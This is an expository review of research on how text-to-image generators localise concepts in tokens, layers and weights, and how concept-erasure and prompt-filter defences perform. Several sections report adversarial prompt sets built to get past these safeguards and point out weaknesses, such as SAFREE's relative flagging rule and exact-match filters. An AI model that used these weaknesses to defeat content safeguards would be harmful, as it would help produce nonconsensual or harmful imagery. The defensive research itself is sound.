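Flux gets most of its text information from T5, which processes text in both directions and has no summarising token like CLIP's. Kaplan and colleagues studied how T5 spreads the meaning of a single item, such as an object or a named place, across its tokens. They kept one token's vector at a time, replaced the rest with padding, generated an image with Flux, and used a vision-language model to check whether the image showed the item.

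T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was enough. In 89% of items, at least one token, and usually one or two, could produce the item alone. In items of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens could not produce the item alone. When the researchers removed all of these tokens, 98.9% of the images that had matched their prompts still did.

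In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, 55% of items had no single token that could produce the object on its own, compared with 11% for T5. Part of that gap comes from the method, because testing a word alone also replaces the end-of-text token, where CLIP concentrates much of the prompt's information. Still, a filter that searches for the one token responsible for an object is more likely to work with T5.

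Kaplan and colleagues showed that one token is often enough to produce an item, but they didn't test whether removing that token makes the item disappear, which anyone designing a defence needs to know. These results therefore don't show that a concept is localised in one token. In the experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the end-of-text vectors are nearly enough on their own but not strictly necessary, since the model still partly works without them. Edits to generators that use T5 have often failed in any case.

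The same study also shows why a word's dictionary meaning is a poor guide to its vector. In about 11% of pairs of items, one item's vectors picked up visible content from the other. For a prompt about bats flying around a baseball stadium, Flux drew baseball bats. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts like this, which were clear to people but which a generator got wrong. In 93% of them, the error was already present in the text encoder's output. Replacing the affected word's vectors with ones from a shorter phrase cut the error rate in one version of Flux from 94% to 14%. The word is the same in both cases, but the denoiser receives quite different vectors. A word list therefore can't account for context, which can make a listed word harmless or an unlisted word harmful.

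### Noise around one embedding

All these experiments vary which positions carry a concept. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead tested how far a single text embedding can move before the concept disappears. They added random noise to the embedding of a prompt for a photo of a church or a cassette player, generated images from it with Stable Diffusion, and ran a standard classifier on the images. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the object.

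| Noise ratio | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church, first guess | 86% | 80% | 75% | 38% | 1% | 1% |
| Church, in first five guesses | 100% | 100% | 91% | 54% | 4% | 2% |
| Cassette player, in first five guesses | 97% | 100% | 74% | 37% | 8% | 0% |

(The classifier's first guess was "cassette player" only 5% of the time even without noise, so only the looser measure is useful for that object.)

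At a noise ratio of 0.3, most images still show a church, so the concept of a church occupies a region of embedding space rather than a single point. Pham and colleagues conclude that erasing one keyword may leave nearby variants untouched. They use this to argue for an erasure method that trains on many contexts.

The conclusion may be right, but the noise test is poor evidence for it. A closed-form edit that erases one vector k, of length 1, with λ = 0, moves any input x by k·x times the full displacement. If x = k + n, where n is random noise, that multiple is 1 + k·n. In 768 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any fixed direction, so for noise as long as k, k·n is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, in size. In this simple setting, an edit aimed at "church" therefore moves noisy versions of it by roughly 96% to 104% of the full displacement, almost exactly as far as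 the keyword itself.

Noise can't imitate real paraphrases, which differ from the keyword in particular directions that a one-phrase edit can miss. In the invented example of the church and the chapel, "chapel" moved by only 60% of the displacement. The test also can't show whether a concept is spread over many tokens, because the noise goes into one prompt's embedding and the experiment doesn't separate the token positions. But the result is a reason to distrust a filter that blocks only exact matches to a stored embedding, since a small change would get past the filter and leave the picture much the same.

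### Generators that need only the words

The encoder seems to make harmful concepts harder to remove, because it mixes meanings and copies them into unexpected positions. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that newer generators can do without most of this mixing.

The researchers built text embeddings without context. To represent "red" in "a red cube", they collected unrelated sentences with "red" in the same position, encoded them all and averaged the vectors for "red". The average keeps the word's general meaning and its position, but contains nothing about a cube. For words that the encoder splits into several tokens, they used only sentences containing the whole word. They then gave these vectors to Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 without retraining anything.

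A vision-language model compared images generated from context-free embeddings with images from ordinary embeddings. For most combinations of model and prompt set, it rated the context-free image as no worse in about 65% of cases. The ordinary image was no worse in 70% to 90% of cases, since the context-free image sometimes won. The generators could also distinguish "a white box on a black box" from the reverse, which they could only have done by inferring the relation from word order. In a smaller study with human judges, most comparisons on two prompt sets showed no clear advantage for either kind of embedding.

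The context-free images were no worse in 88% to 100% of cases for prompts with a single object, but only 42% to 57% for long, detailed prompts and 24% to 37% for prompts that asked for written text in the picture. The older U-Net generators failed almost completely, at 4% for SDXL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. To check that the denoiser was responsible, Spingarn and colleagues compared a transformer and a U-Net with the same T5 encoder on a synthetic task. The transformer reached 68% and the U-Net 26%.

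Spingarn and colleagues conclude that generators often don't use the context in a text embedding. Their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that newer generators can often work without it. A model might use context when it is there and rely on word order when it isn't. Kaplan and colleagues' baseball bats came from FLUX.1, which Spingarn and colleagues also tested, so context clearly sometimes affects its pictures.

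This is evidence against the claim that many parts of the prompt carry a concept. If separate words and their order are enough for a modern generator, then for many prompts a filter that checks one word at a time has access to everything the generator needs. But the denoiser then combines the words. Words that are harmless individually can describe a harmful scene, and in these models the scene may take shape only after the text has passed every filter. Much of the evidence about end-of-text tokens, and most erasure research, comes from the older designs that failed Spingarn and colleagues' test.

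### Filters that single out risky tokens

Two defences that look for the tokens responsible for a prompt's harmful meaning have had some success, which suggests that this meaning is not spread evenly over the prompt. Neither defence changes the generator's weights.

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start from a list of phrases for the unwanted concept and put their embeddings into the columns of a matrix C. The span of these columns is the unsafe subspace. The filter then leaves out each token of the prompt in turn and averages the vectors of the rest. If p̄₋ᵢ is the average without token i, the part of it outside the unsafe subspace is

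d₋ᵢ = (I − P) p̄₋ᵢ, with P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

If leaving out token i moves the prompt away from the unsafe subspace, d₋ᵢ becomes longer. SAFREE flags token i when the length of d₋ᵢ is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens. It removes the unsafe part of each flagged token's vector, keeps the result within the span of the prompt's averages so that the prompt stays coherent, and leaves the other tokens unchanged. A further step sets how long SAFREE uses the altered embedding, and another adjusts the image features directly.

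SAFREE flags tokens by comparing them with the rest of the prompt, so it can succeed only when some tokens stand out. In a four-token prompt, for example, leaving out any of the first three tokens might give a length of 1.00, and leaving out the fourth might give 1.05. The filter flags the fourth because its length is 5% above the average of the others. If all four tokens contribute equally to an unsafe meaning, the lengths are the same and the filter flags nothing, however close the prompt is to the unsafe subspace.

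They often do on real prompts. The table gives Yoon and colleagues' measurements of the share of prompts that produced nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the closed-form edits UCE and RECE for comparison. Researchers crafted every prompt set except I2P to get past safeguards, mostly by automated search.

| Prompt set | No defence | UCE | RECE | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 10.3% | 6.4% | 3.4% |
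| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 33.1% | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 43.0% | 65.5% | 28.2% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 66.7% | 38.1% | 38.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 58.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the flagged tokens. When Yoon and colleagues switched off the two further steps, the rate still fell to 41.7% on P4D and 59.7% on MMA-Diffusion. The method also works on a transformer. In Stable Diffusion 3, it cut the rate on MMA-Diffusion from 52.8% to 16.5%, although the rate on Ring-A-Bell fell only from 64.6% to 43.0%. CLIP scores on harmless captions hardly changed. When the method was used to remove Van Gogh's style, an AI judge recognised his style in 35% of images, down from 95%, but the judge's accuracy on other painters also fell, from 95% to 85%.

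SAFREE's 81% reduction on I2P suggests that in many of the prompts people actually write, the harmful meaning is concentrated in a few tokens rather than spread across the whole prompt, even when a toxicity classifier would flag nothing. Between 11% and 59% of crafted prompts still succeed. None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about SAFREE and could exploit the obvious weakness in its relative rule.

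PurifyGen, a filter from Cao and colleagues, uses a list of toxic concepts and a list of clean ones. It measures how much of each token's vector lies outside the meanings on each list, and flags the token if the toxic list is the closer match. In a sentence about a man's murder, it should flag the verb but not "man". It then removes the toxic directions from the flagged vectors and moves them towards the clean concepts. Because PurifyGen tests each token separately, it could flag every token in a prompt, which SAFREE's rule can't do. Cao and colleagues report less unsafe output than earlier training-free methods on the same five prompt sets.

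Both filters leave unflagged positions unchanged, including anything the encoder has copied into them. With CLIP, harmful content is therefore likely to get through in the end-of-text tokens unless the filter flags those too. But the copying can also help with detection, because the end-of-text vector summarises the whole prompt and a filter that checks it can find a harmful combination that no single word reveals. In newer generators, the denoiser can assemble the scene from separate words, so that combination may not appear anywhere in the text embedding.

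## Layers: experiments that swap or restore internal signals

To remove a concept from the model rather than filter its prompts, developers have to know which weights to change. Researchers have looked for those weights by altering the signals in a few layers while the model generates an image, then checking whether the concept disappears or comes back. The layers they find depend heavily on how they alter the signals.

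### Repairing one layer at a time

Researchers first used causal tracing to find where language models store facts. Basu and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion in 2023. For a prompt such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", causal tracing involves running the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model generates a picture normally, and the researchers record each layer's output.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", and the picture loses the style.
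3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one layer's output with the clean recording, at every denoising step.

If the style returns, that layer counts as causal for the style. The researchers tested each of the 70 layers they distinguished in the U-Net this way, and scored each restored image by its CLIP similarity to the original caption. To set the threshold for success, they had people judge images from ten prompts for each kind of attribute.

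The captions covered four kinds of attribute. For objects, 168 captions placed 24 everyday things in seven locations. For style, 560 captions combined 80 objects with seven styles, and for colour, another 560 combined 80 objects with seven colours. For action, 56 captions described 14 animals performing four actions. Basu and colleagues also wrote captions about viewpoint and number, but left them out because even the unedited model often got these wrong.

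Causal layers were spread throughout the U-Net, most densely in the half that enlarges the latent, and they differed between attributes. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back only actions. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, although UCE and many other edits change them. Self-attention layers and residual blocks, which process the image features without using the text, had a larger effect.

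The recording comes from a run in which the style was already taking shape, so copying a layer's output can also copy part of the developing picture. The results don't show, then, that the U-Net stores each style many times over. Another experiment supports this reading. When the researchers added noise to the whole text embedding instead of just the subject's vectors, restoring certain single layers still gave an image close to the original. The content must have come largely from the copied signals, because the text no longer supplied it. Causal tracing therefore shows which layers carry information about a style, and those may differ from the layers whose weights produce it.

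### A single layer in the text encoder

In the text encoder, by contrast, the same procedure could restore the picture at only one place, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject (the end of "Van Gogh", for example). This was true for all four kinds of attribute.

Basu and colleagues used this finding to design DIFF-QUICKFIX, the sub-second closed-form edit. It changes only the output matrix of that first layer, so that the erased phrase produces the output of a replacement phrase. Applying the same edit to any of the other 11 self-attention layers changed the pictures little. Editing the first layer removed styles and objects about as well as slower fine-tuning methods, judging by CLIP scores. It could also update facts. After an edit to the phrase for the US president, similarity to the outdated answer fell from 28 to 23, and similarity to the new one rose from 22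 to 29.

The edit also scaled well. Erasing 50 artists at once lowered the average CLIP score against the artists' names from 29 to 21, a drop close to the gap Lu and colleagues found between unedited and edited models. In separate tests that erased one concept at a time, scores for nine other concepts hardly changed.

These are good results for a change to one matrix, but the test prompts named the artist or object outright. The edit also leaves the denoiser unchanged, so any text embedding that used to produce Van Gogh's style still does, and the protection lasts only as long as the edited encoder stays in place. Finding a single causal layer in the encoder therefore helps a maker intercept a name, but the ability to paint in the style remains in the model as residual knowledge.

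### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Whether the text encoder has a single causal layer depends on the model. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on several other generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 again had a single causal layer in its encoder. SDXL, which uses two encoders from the CLIP family, had none, and neither did DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5. The researchers suggest that the single layer appears only when a generator uses one CLIP encoder and no others. In the U-Nets, only about 5% of SDXL's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strongly causal layer.

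The researchers therefore tried another method, LOCOGEN, which changes the prompt that layers receive instead of the layers' outputs. Normally, every cross-attention layer receives the same text embedding. LOCOGEN gives most of them the original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but gives a few adjacent layers a version without the artist's name. If the picture loses the style, those layers control it. The researchers test every run of m adjacent layers and look for the smallest m at which some run changes the CLIP score enough.

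LOCOGEN keeps the search manageable by considering only adjacent layers. SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers contain 68 runs of three adjacent layers, but 54,740 possible sets of three. This restriction means LOCOGEN can't find a controlling set whose layers are far apart.

In most models, two to five layers were enough. The table gives the number of the first layer in each controlling run.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
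|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, had the same controlling layers as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training images. Five people checked the results by comparing 132 pairs of images, each with a normal picture and one made with the altered prompt in the chosen layers. They judged that the attribute had changed in 92.58% of cases.

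DeepFloyd was the exception. Three layers starting at layer 6 controlled who appeared as the British monarch, but the layers that controlled who appeared as the president of the United States started at layer 12. In such a model, a maker who locates a concept with one prompt can't assume that a related prompt uses the same layers.

Basu and colleagues then applied a closed-form edit, LOCOEDIT, to the keys and values of the layers that LOCOGEN had found. This worked better than editing every cross-attention layer. The edits reduced CLIP scores for artists' styles most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, but they failed in DeepFloyd.

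The researchers blame DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, for LOCOEDIT's failure. LOCOEDIT redirects only the vector of the subject's last token. This suits CLIP, where that token can gather the subject's meaning, but T5 may put important information in other tokens. With Kaplan and colleagues' pelican, for example, the edit would change "an" and miss "lic", the only piece that could produce the bird. LOCOEDIT may therefore have failed in DeepFloyd because it changed the response to the wrong vector, so the failure is weak evidence that it chose the wrong layers.

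### Why the two methods disagree

Causal tracing located style throughout Stable Diffusion's U-Net, while LOCOGEN located it in two layers. Both results can be correct, because the methods test different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to these experiments on language models, explains the difference. Copying a clean signal into a corrupted run, as causal tracing does, shows whether that signal is sufficient to restore a behaviour. To test whether the signal was necessary, researchers copy a corrupted signal into a clean run. LOCOGEN is close to this second test, because it withholds the artist's name from a few layers in an otherwise normal run.

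Suppose either of two layers, A and B, can put a church in the picture on its own. Restoring either one brings the church back, so causal tracing finds both. But withholding the word from only one changes nothing, because the other still works, so a test of necessity that tries one layer at a time would miss both. Now suppose the church appears only if both layers work. Restoring just one doesn't bring the church back, but withholding the word from either one removes it.

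A maker should worry most about the first arrangement, since an edit to A would leave B working. LOCOGEN's results are somewhat reassuring because, on some prompts at least, the other layers didn't make up for the loss. When it withheld an artist's name from two or three layers, the style usually disappeared even though all the other cross-attention layers still received the name.

The methods also change different parts of the model. LOCOGEN changes only the text input to cross-attention, whereas causal tracing can replace the output of any layer, including layers that never receive the text directly. The name "Van Gogh" could affect the image through two cross-attention layers, with many other layers then carrying the resulting brushstrokes and colours. That would explain both results, but confirming it would take an experiment that combined the two interventions.

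Neither method shows that the concept is stored in the layers it picks out. The two layers that need to receive "Van Gogh" might do little more than pass on a signal, while later layers produce the style. Those later layers might respond in the same way to a description that never names him. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For? (2023)* describes another difficulty for such experiments in general, which is that a model can represent the same feature elsewhere or have backup parts that become active only when something disturbs the main ones. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested, so an experiment on a few hundred captions cannot establish that a concept is localised for every input.

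### Location and successful edits

Even an accurate map of where information flows may not show where to edit. The best evidence comes from language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J had completed correctly, such as the country a city is in. They used causal tracing to locate each fact among the model's layers. They then edited different layers with ROME, a closed-form method, to replace the fact with a false one, and measured how close each edit came to raising the new answer's probability to 100%.

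Edits did not work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact, so tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

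Replacing a fact is a different task from erasing one, so Hase and colleagues also tested erasure, along with three other kinds of edit and three more editing methods. In every combination, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information built up at others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this account, tracing can show where the model carries a fact without showing the best place to change it.

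That finding came from tests of simple facts in language models with up to six billion parameters, so it may not carry over fully to pictures. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, tracing did point to the one self-attention layer where DIFF-QUICKFIX worked. But the U-Net looks more like GPT-J, because UCE changes cross-attention layers, which tracing mostly marked as unimportant, and still removes many concepts when the prompt names them. So an edit that works at some layer is poor evidence that the layer held the concept.

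*LACUNA (2026)* cites a 2025 study of language models that reached the same conclusion as Hase and colleagues, and identifies a more basic problem. Nobody knows where an ordinary trained model keeps a piece of knowledge, so researchers can't check a localisation method against the right answer. Checking it against another method is circular, since both could be wrong. *LACUNA* avoids this problem for language models by setting where the model will store certain information before training it on that information.

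### Written words in one layer

LOCOGEN's approach is harder to use on newer generators. In a U-Net, a researcher can change the text for one cross-attention layer and leave the rest alone. This doesn't work well in Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux because their denoisers update the text vectors from layer to layer. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded the text's keys and values from a run with one prompt and inserted them, one layer at a time, into a run with another prompt.

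Experiments that swap or restore internal signals have identified the layers that control written words in a picture, such as the word on a road sign. This is the strongest evidence for localisation at the level of layers. Three of 70 attention layers controlled the words in SDXL (0.61% of the model's parameters), one of 22 in DeepFloyd (0.21%) and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3 (0.23%).

The layers were also specialised. When the researchers inserted signals from a prompt that changed both the written word and the scene, the picture showed the new word but kept the old scene. An edit confined to such layers should therefore have few side effects. When the researchers fine-tuned only the three layers in SDXL to improve its spelling, the model's pictures stayed varied, whereas fine-tuning all the cross-attention layers sharply reduced their variety.

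Staniszewski and colleagues also tested 400 prompts for pictures containing an offensive word. Their defence gives the located layers a harmless word while the rest of the model receives the original prompt. They automatically extracted the words from the finished images and scored them for toxicity.

| Defence | SDXL | DeepFloyd | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.222 | 0.555 | 0.571 |
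| Negative prompt | 0.052 | 0.250 | 0.407 |
| Harmless word in the located layers | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Harmless word in the whole model | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Replacing the word in one to three layers worked almost as well as replacing it everywhere, and changed the rest of the picture less. But the defence needs something else to spot the offensive word in the prompt first, and it doesn't reduce the model's ability to write that word. Lettering is also unusual because the prompt has to spell out exactly what should appear, whereas nudity and violence can appear without any particular word in the prompt.

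### Tracing concepts in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied a much wider range of concepts in three transformer-based generators: Flux, PixArt-α and SANA. Instead of testing every group of blocks, they measured how much the words for a concept add to the image in each block. For text token j and image location i, the contribution is

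‖Σ_h a_ij^h · v_j^h · W_o^h‖

where h runs over the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), a is the attention weight, v is the token's value and W_o is the matrix that produces the head's output. They averaged this over image locations, prompts and random seeds, and ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they gave the top K blocks a neutral prompt, such as one with "a character" in place of "the Batman", and looked at whether Batman disappeared.

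The number of blocks that carried a concept varied with the model, the category and the individual concept. SANA concentrated concepts in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. In Flux, withholding the name from two of 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters but weakened animals much less. In PixArt-α, four of 28 blocks were enough to remove about 80% of artists' styles. Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. Simple, abstract styles generally needed fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones, although this comparison relies on a language model's description of the artists.

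Although twelve of 28 blocks is a sizable part of a model, Zarei and colleagues found that fine-tuning just five blocks of PixArt-α erased artists' styles about as well as fine-tuning all its blocks, with less damage to other styles. As in GPT-J, the number of places that carry a concept doesn't determine how many a maker has to edit. These tests used prompts that named the artist, so they don't show whether the style could still be produced in some other way.

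In Flux, the results also depend on what the researchers replace. *SHIFT (2026)* describes two routes by which text reaches the Flux.1 denoiser: the list of token vectors, and a single vector that summarises the prompt and adjusts the calculations inside the blocks. Zarei and colleagues replaced the text in the first route. If a concept survives that replacement, other blocks or the summary vector may still carry it.

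Another gap is in Flux's later blocks. *DifFRACT (2026)*, which traces how the model's internal features affect one another, describes 19 blocks that process text and image with separate weights, followed by 38 that process them together. It analyses only the first 19, and *SHIFT* also works mainly on those. The later 38 make up two-thirds of the blocks, and the text's contribution is much harder to separate from the image's there.

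### Harmful concepts, named and unnamed

Most of this evidence comes from harmless content. Basu and colleagues traced objects, styles, colours and actions in 2023, and the follow-up traced styles, objects and facts. Zarei and colleagues did include 50 harmful targets, covering nudity and violence, and for each they used ten prompts to locate the concept and 20 to test the result. But they report these targets as one group, so we can't tell whether nudity occupies fewer blocks than violence. They tested erasure on styles and copyrighted characters, but not on the harmful targets. There is still no good layer-level evidence that a maker can locate a harmful concept and then remove it by editing those layers.

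The harmful prompts in these experiments also named what the picture should show, and the neutral versions used "a person" instead. Many prompts in I2P lead to nudity without mentioning it, so there is no word to replace. The model fills in details that those prompts leave open, and may use different layers to do so.

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied how models fill in such details, using gender, age and race as examples. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts such as "a photo of a person", sorted the images with a classifier, and trained simple classifiers to predict the outcome from each layer's output. The predictions were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. This makes sense because the prompt has no word about these details for cross-attention to pass on, so the choice has to come from the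 starting noise.

The researchers then tried to balance the outcomes by adding a fixed vector to the output of a few layers during generation. They measured the remaining imbalance on a scale where zero means the outcomes match the intended proportions. For gender, it fell from 0.564 to 0.085 when they changed self-attention layers, but only to 0.365 when they changed cross-attention layers in the same blocks. The study didn't test harmful content, but if nudity that the prompt doesn't mention arises in a similar way, experiments that swap words could lead a maker to the wrong layers.

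The choice of layers mattered, but it wasn't decisive. In SDXL, Zaleska and colleagues added a vector to self-attention layers to turn pictures of "the USA president" into pictures of Barack Obama. Adding it to the 20 best of 70 layers succeeded in 83% of images, and adding it to all 70 succeeded in 91% but damaged the pictures. Using 20 random layers still succeeded in 51%. The advantage of self-attention was much less clear for permanent edits. When the researchers fine-tuned weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5, self-attention layers gave a better balance for gender, but cross-attention layers did better for age and race.

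## Neurons and parameters: experiments that switch parts off

A layer of an image generator can contain thousands of neurons (the numbers in the layer's output) and millions of parameters (its weights). If a concept depended on only a few of these, a maker could switch them off and leave the rest of the layer alone. Some attempts to do this have worked very well, and they are the strongest evidence that concepts are localised.

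### Silencing the neurons behind a painter's name

In 2024, Basu and colleagues searched for neurons linked to particular artists in the cross-attention layers they had found to control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the keys and values that these layers compute from the end of an artist's name, they compared each neuron's output on prompts that named the artist with its output on prompts that named no style. They ranked the neurons by z-score, which measures the difference between the two sets of outputs relative to their normal variation, and silenced the top ones while the model generated images.

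Silencing 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons removed a painter's style, and the pictures' CLIP scores against the artists' names fell. Silencing more neurons removed more of the style but made the pictures worse. Basu and colleagues think the pictures got worse because the same neurons also carry information about other attributes.

All of these neurons are where the artist's name enters the denoiser, so, like their layers, they may do little more than pass the name on.

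### ConceptPrune

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) edits a part of the model further from the text, the feed-forward layers in the transformer blocks of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. These layers are small two-step networks that process each image location separately. ConceptPrune sets some of the weights in the second step to zero. Researchers have also used this technique, called pruning, to stop models reproducing memorised training images.

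1. It runs the model on pairs of prompts, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", from the same starting noise, and records the inputs to the second step.
2. It gives every weight the score |W_ij| · ‖h_j‖, where W_ij is the weight and ‖h_j‖ is the overall size of the input that the weight multiplies, taken over all the prompts and image locations.
3. In each row of the weight matrix, it takes the few per cent of weights that score highest on the Van Gogh prompts. Of these, it selects the ones that score higher with the style than without it.
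4. It repeats this for roughly the first ten of 50 denoising steps, and zeroes every weight that it selected at any of them.

Chavhan and colleagues call the selected weights "skilled neurons". Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies an input of size 4 on the Van Gogh prompts and size 3 on the plain prompts. Its scores are 2.0 and 1.5. Because 2.0 is larger than 1.5, the method selects the weight if 2.0 is also high enough for its row. The weight is the same in both scores, so the comparison between them depends only on whether the input is larger when the prompt names Van Gogh. Even a slightly larger input counts, so a skilled neuron may have little to do with Van Gogh in particular.

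The selected weights made up less than 3% of the matrices the researchers considered, and about 0.12% of the whole model. After pruning, the number of I2P prompts that led to nudity fell from 796 to 47. When the researchers erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, a classifier still recognised the target in 1.8% of images on average, and the other objects in 80.4%. Erasing one breed of dog, the English springer, also removed a few related breeds. Searching for prompts tailored to the pruned model still brought nudity back in 64.8% of cases. In the final version of the paper, Chavhan and colleagues add that pruning the second step of the feed-forward layers worked better than pruning the first step or the cross-attention matrices.

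Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) got noticeably worse results with ConceptPrune than the original paper did. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, they ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that the target object remained recognisable in 13% of images, while accuracy on other objects was 66%. Tailored attempts to recover an erased church succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 22% in the original paper. They used a slightly different model and had to guess one setting that the original paper doesn't specify, so both sets of figures could be right. But if the outcome depends this much on settings, the 0.12% figure measures how much ConceptPrune removed, not how much of the model a concept occupies.

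### A score for every parameter

ConceptPrune's score measures how active a weight is. Nguyen and colleagues' method, CAD (Component Attribution for Diffusion Models), instead estimates how much the concept would weaken if the weight were set to zero.

This requires a number, J, for how strongly the model responds to a concept c. For erasure, the researchers use

J = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, ∅) − ε_θ(z_t, c)‖²

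which is the average squared difference between the noise predictions with and without the concept's name. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the same difference. If J were zero, naming the concept would have no effect on the picture.

The obvious way to measure a parameter's contribution is to set it to zero and calculate J again, but a generator has far too many parameters for that. An earlier method, developed for image classifiers and language models, switched off random sets of parts and fitted a linear formula to the results. It needed 100,000 trials or more to explain a single prediction. CAD uses a first-order approximation instead. If a parameter w changes by a small amount δ, J changes by about δ · ∂J/∂w. Setting w to zero is a change of −w, so

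J(before) − J(after) ≈ w · ∂J/∂w

The right-hand side is the parameter's score. A single forward and backward pass through the model gives the derivatives for all the parameters. The score of a set of parameters is the sum of their individual scores.

For example, if w = 0.2 and ∂J/∂w = 3, the score is 0.6. Zeroing this parameter should lower J by about 0.6, so the parameter promotes the concept. If w = −0.2 and the derivative is still 3, the score is −0.6, and zeroing the parameter should make the concept stronger.

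The approximation ignores interactions between parameters, which matters if one can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose J = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), with a = b = 1. Either parameter alone keeps J at 1, so both derivatives are zero, and so are both scores. Yet zeroing both parameters would reduce J to 0. Nguyen and colleagues checked the approximation in 1,000 trials, each zeroing a small random set of parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The predicted changes in J correlated well with the real ones, which suggests that the approximation works for typical parameters. But a small random set will rarely contain both members of a pair that compensate for each other, so the check would probably miss this kind of error.

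### From 798 detections to 43

Nguyen and colleagues propose the localisation hypothesis that each concept depends on a small set of parameters, and that removing them stops the model from generating that concept without affecting others. To test it, they zeroed the highest-scoring parameters in the U-Net's feed-forward layers. An edit takes about a minute and needs no training.

For nudity, they calculated the scores from the prompt "naked" and zeroed at most 0.075% of the parameters. On the I2P prompts, the number of NudeNet detections fell from 798 to 43. Image quality on ordinary captions didn't suffer. The CLIP score went from 31.32 to 31.30, and the FID improved from 14.1 to 12.4. No other method in the comparison did as well on all three measures. This is strong evidence that a harmful concept depends on a small part of a model.

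In a model of this size, 0.075% is still more than 100,000 weights. The method also limits how many weights it can zero in each row of a matrix, which forces it to spread them out. The result shows that a small share of the weights is enough, but not that those weights are concentrated in one place.

The edit was also uneven. Detections of female nudity fell from 300 to 12, but those for one category of male nudity fell only from 18 to 13. The counts are small, but UCE's edit for the word "nudity" showed a similar imbalance. In both cases, the researchers defined the concept with a single word.

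Changing fewer weights doesn't guarantee less damage to other concepts. Nguyen and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, zeroing 0.1% of the parameters each time. The share of images with a recognisable target fell from 78.2% to 1.8% on average, but accuracy on the other objects also fell, from 78.2% to 71.2%. In the same test, UCE, which rewrites whole matrices, left 3.3% of targets recognisable and did no measurable damage to the other objects on average.

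The results were weaker on other models. Nudity detections fell from 761 to 277 in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers zeroed at most 0.03% of the parameters in two newer models, and detections fell from 748 to 95 in SDXL and from 514 to 157 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The CLIP score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 also dropped, from 32.1 to 30.6. Nudity may be more spread out in these models, or the edits may have zeroed too few parameters or the wrong ones.

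### Two readings of the stress tests

Nguyen and colleagues also tested CAD on two of the crafted prompt sets that SAFREE faced. Detections fell from 1,941 to 62 on MMA-Diffusion and from 414 to 5 on Ring-A-Bell. Those prompts were fixed in advance, but in two other tests, P4D and UnlearnDiff, an optimiser tailored prompts to each edited model, and nudity came back about two thirds of the time.

| Method | Detections on I2P | Nudity returned, P4D | Nudity returned, UnlearnDiff |
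|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 798 | – | – |
| UCE | 229 | 83% | 84% |
| RECE | 98 | 63% | 68% |
| ESD | 88 | 69% | 76% |
| ConceptPrune | 62 | 76% | 78% |
| CAD | 43 | 69% | 68% |

Nguyen and colleagues take these results as further support for localisation. CAD resisted tailored attempts to bring back the removed concept better than UCE and ConceptPrune did, and about as well as RECE. They attribute this to CAD finding the parameters that store the knowledge.

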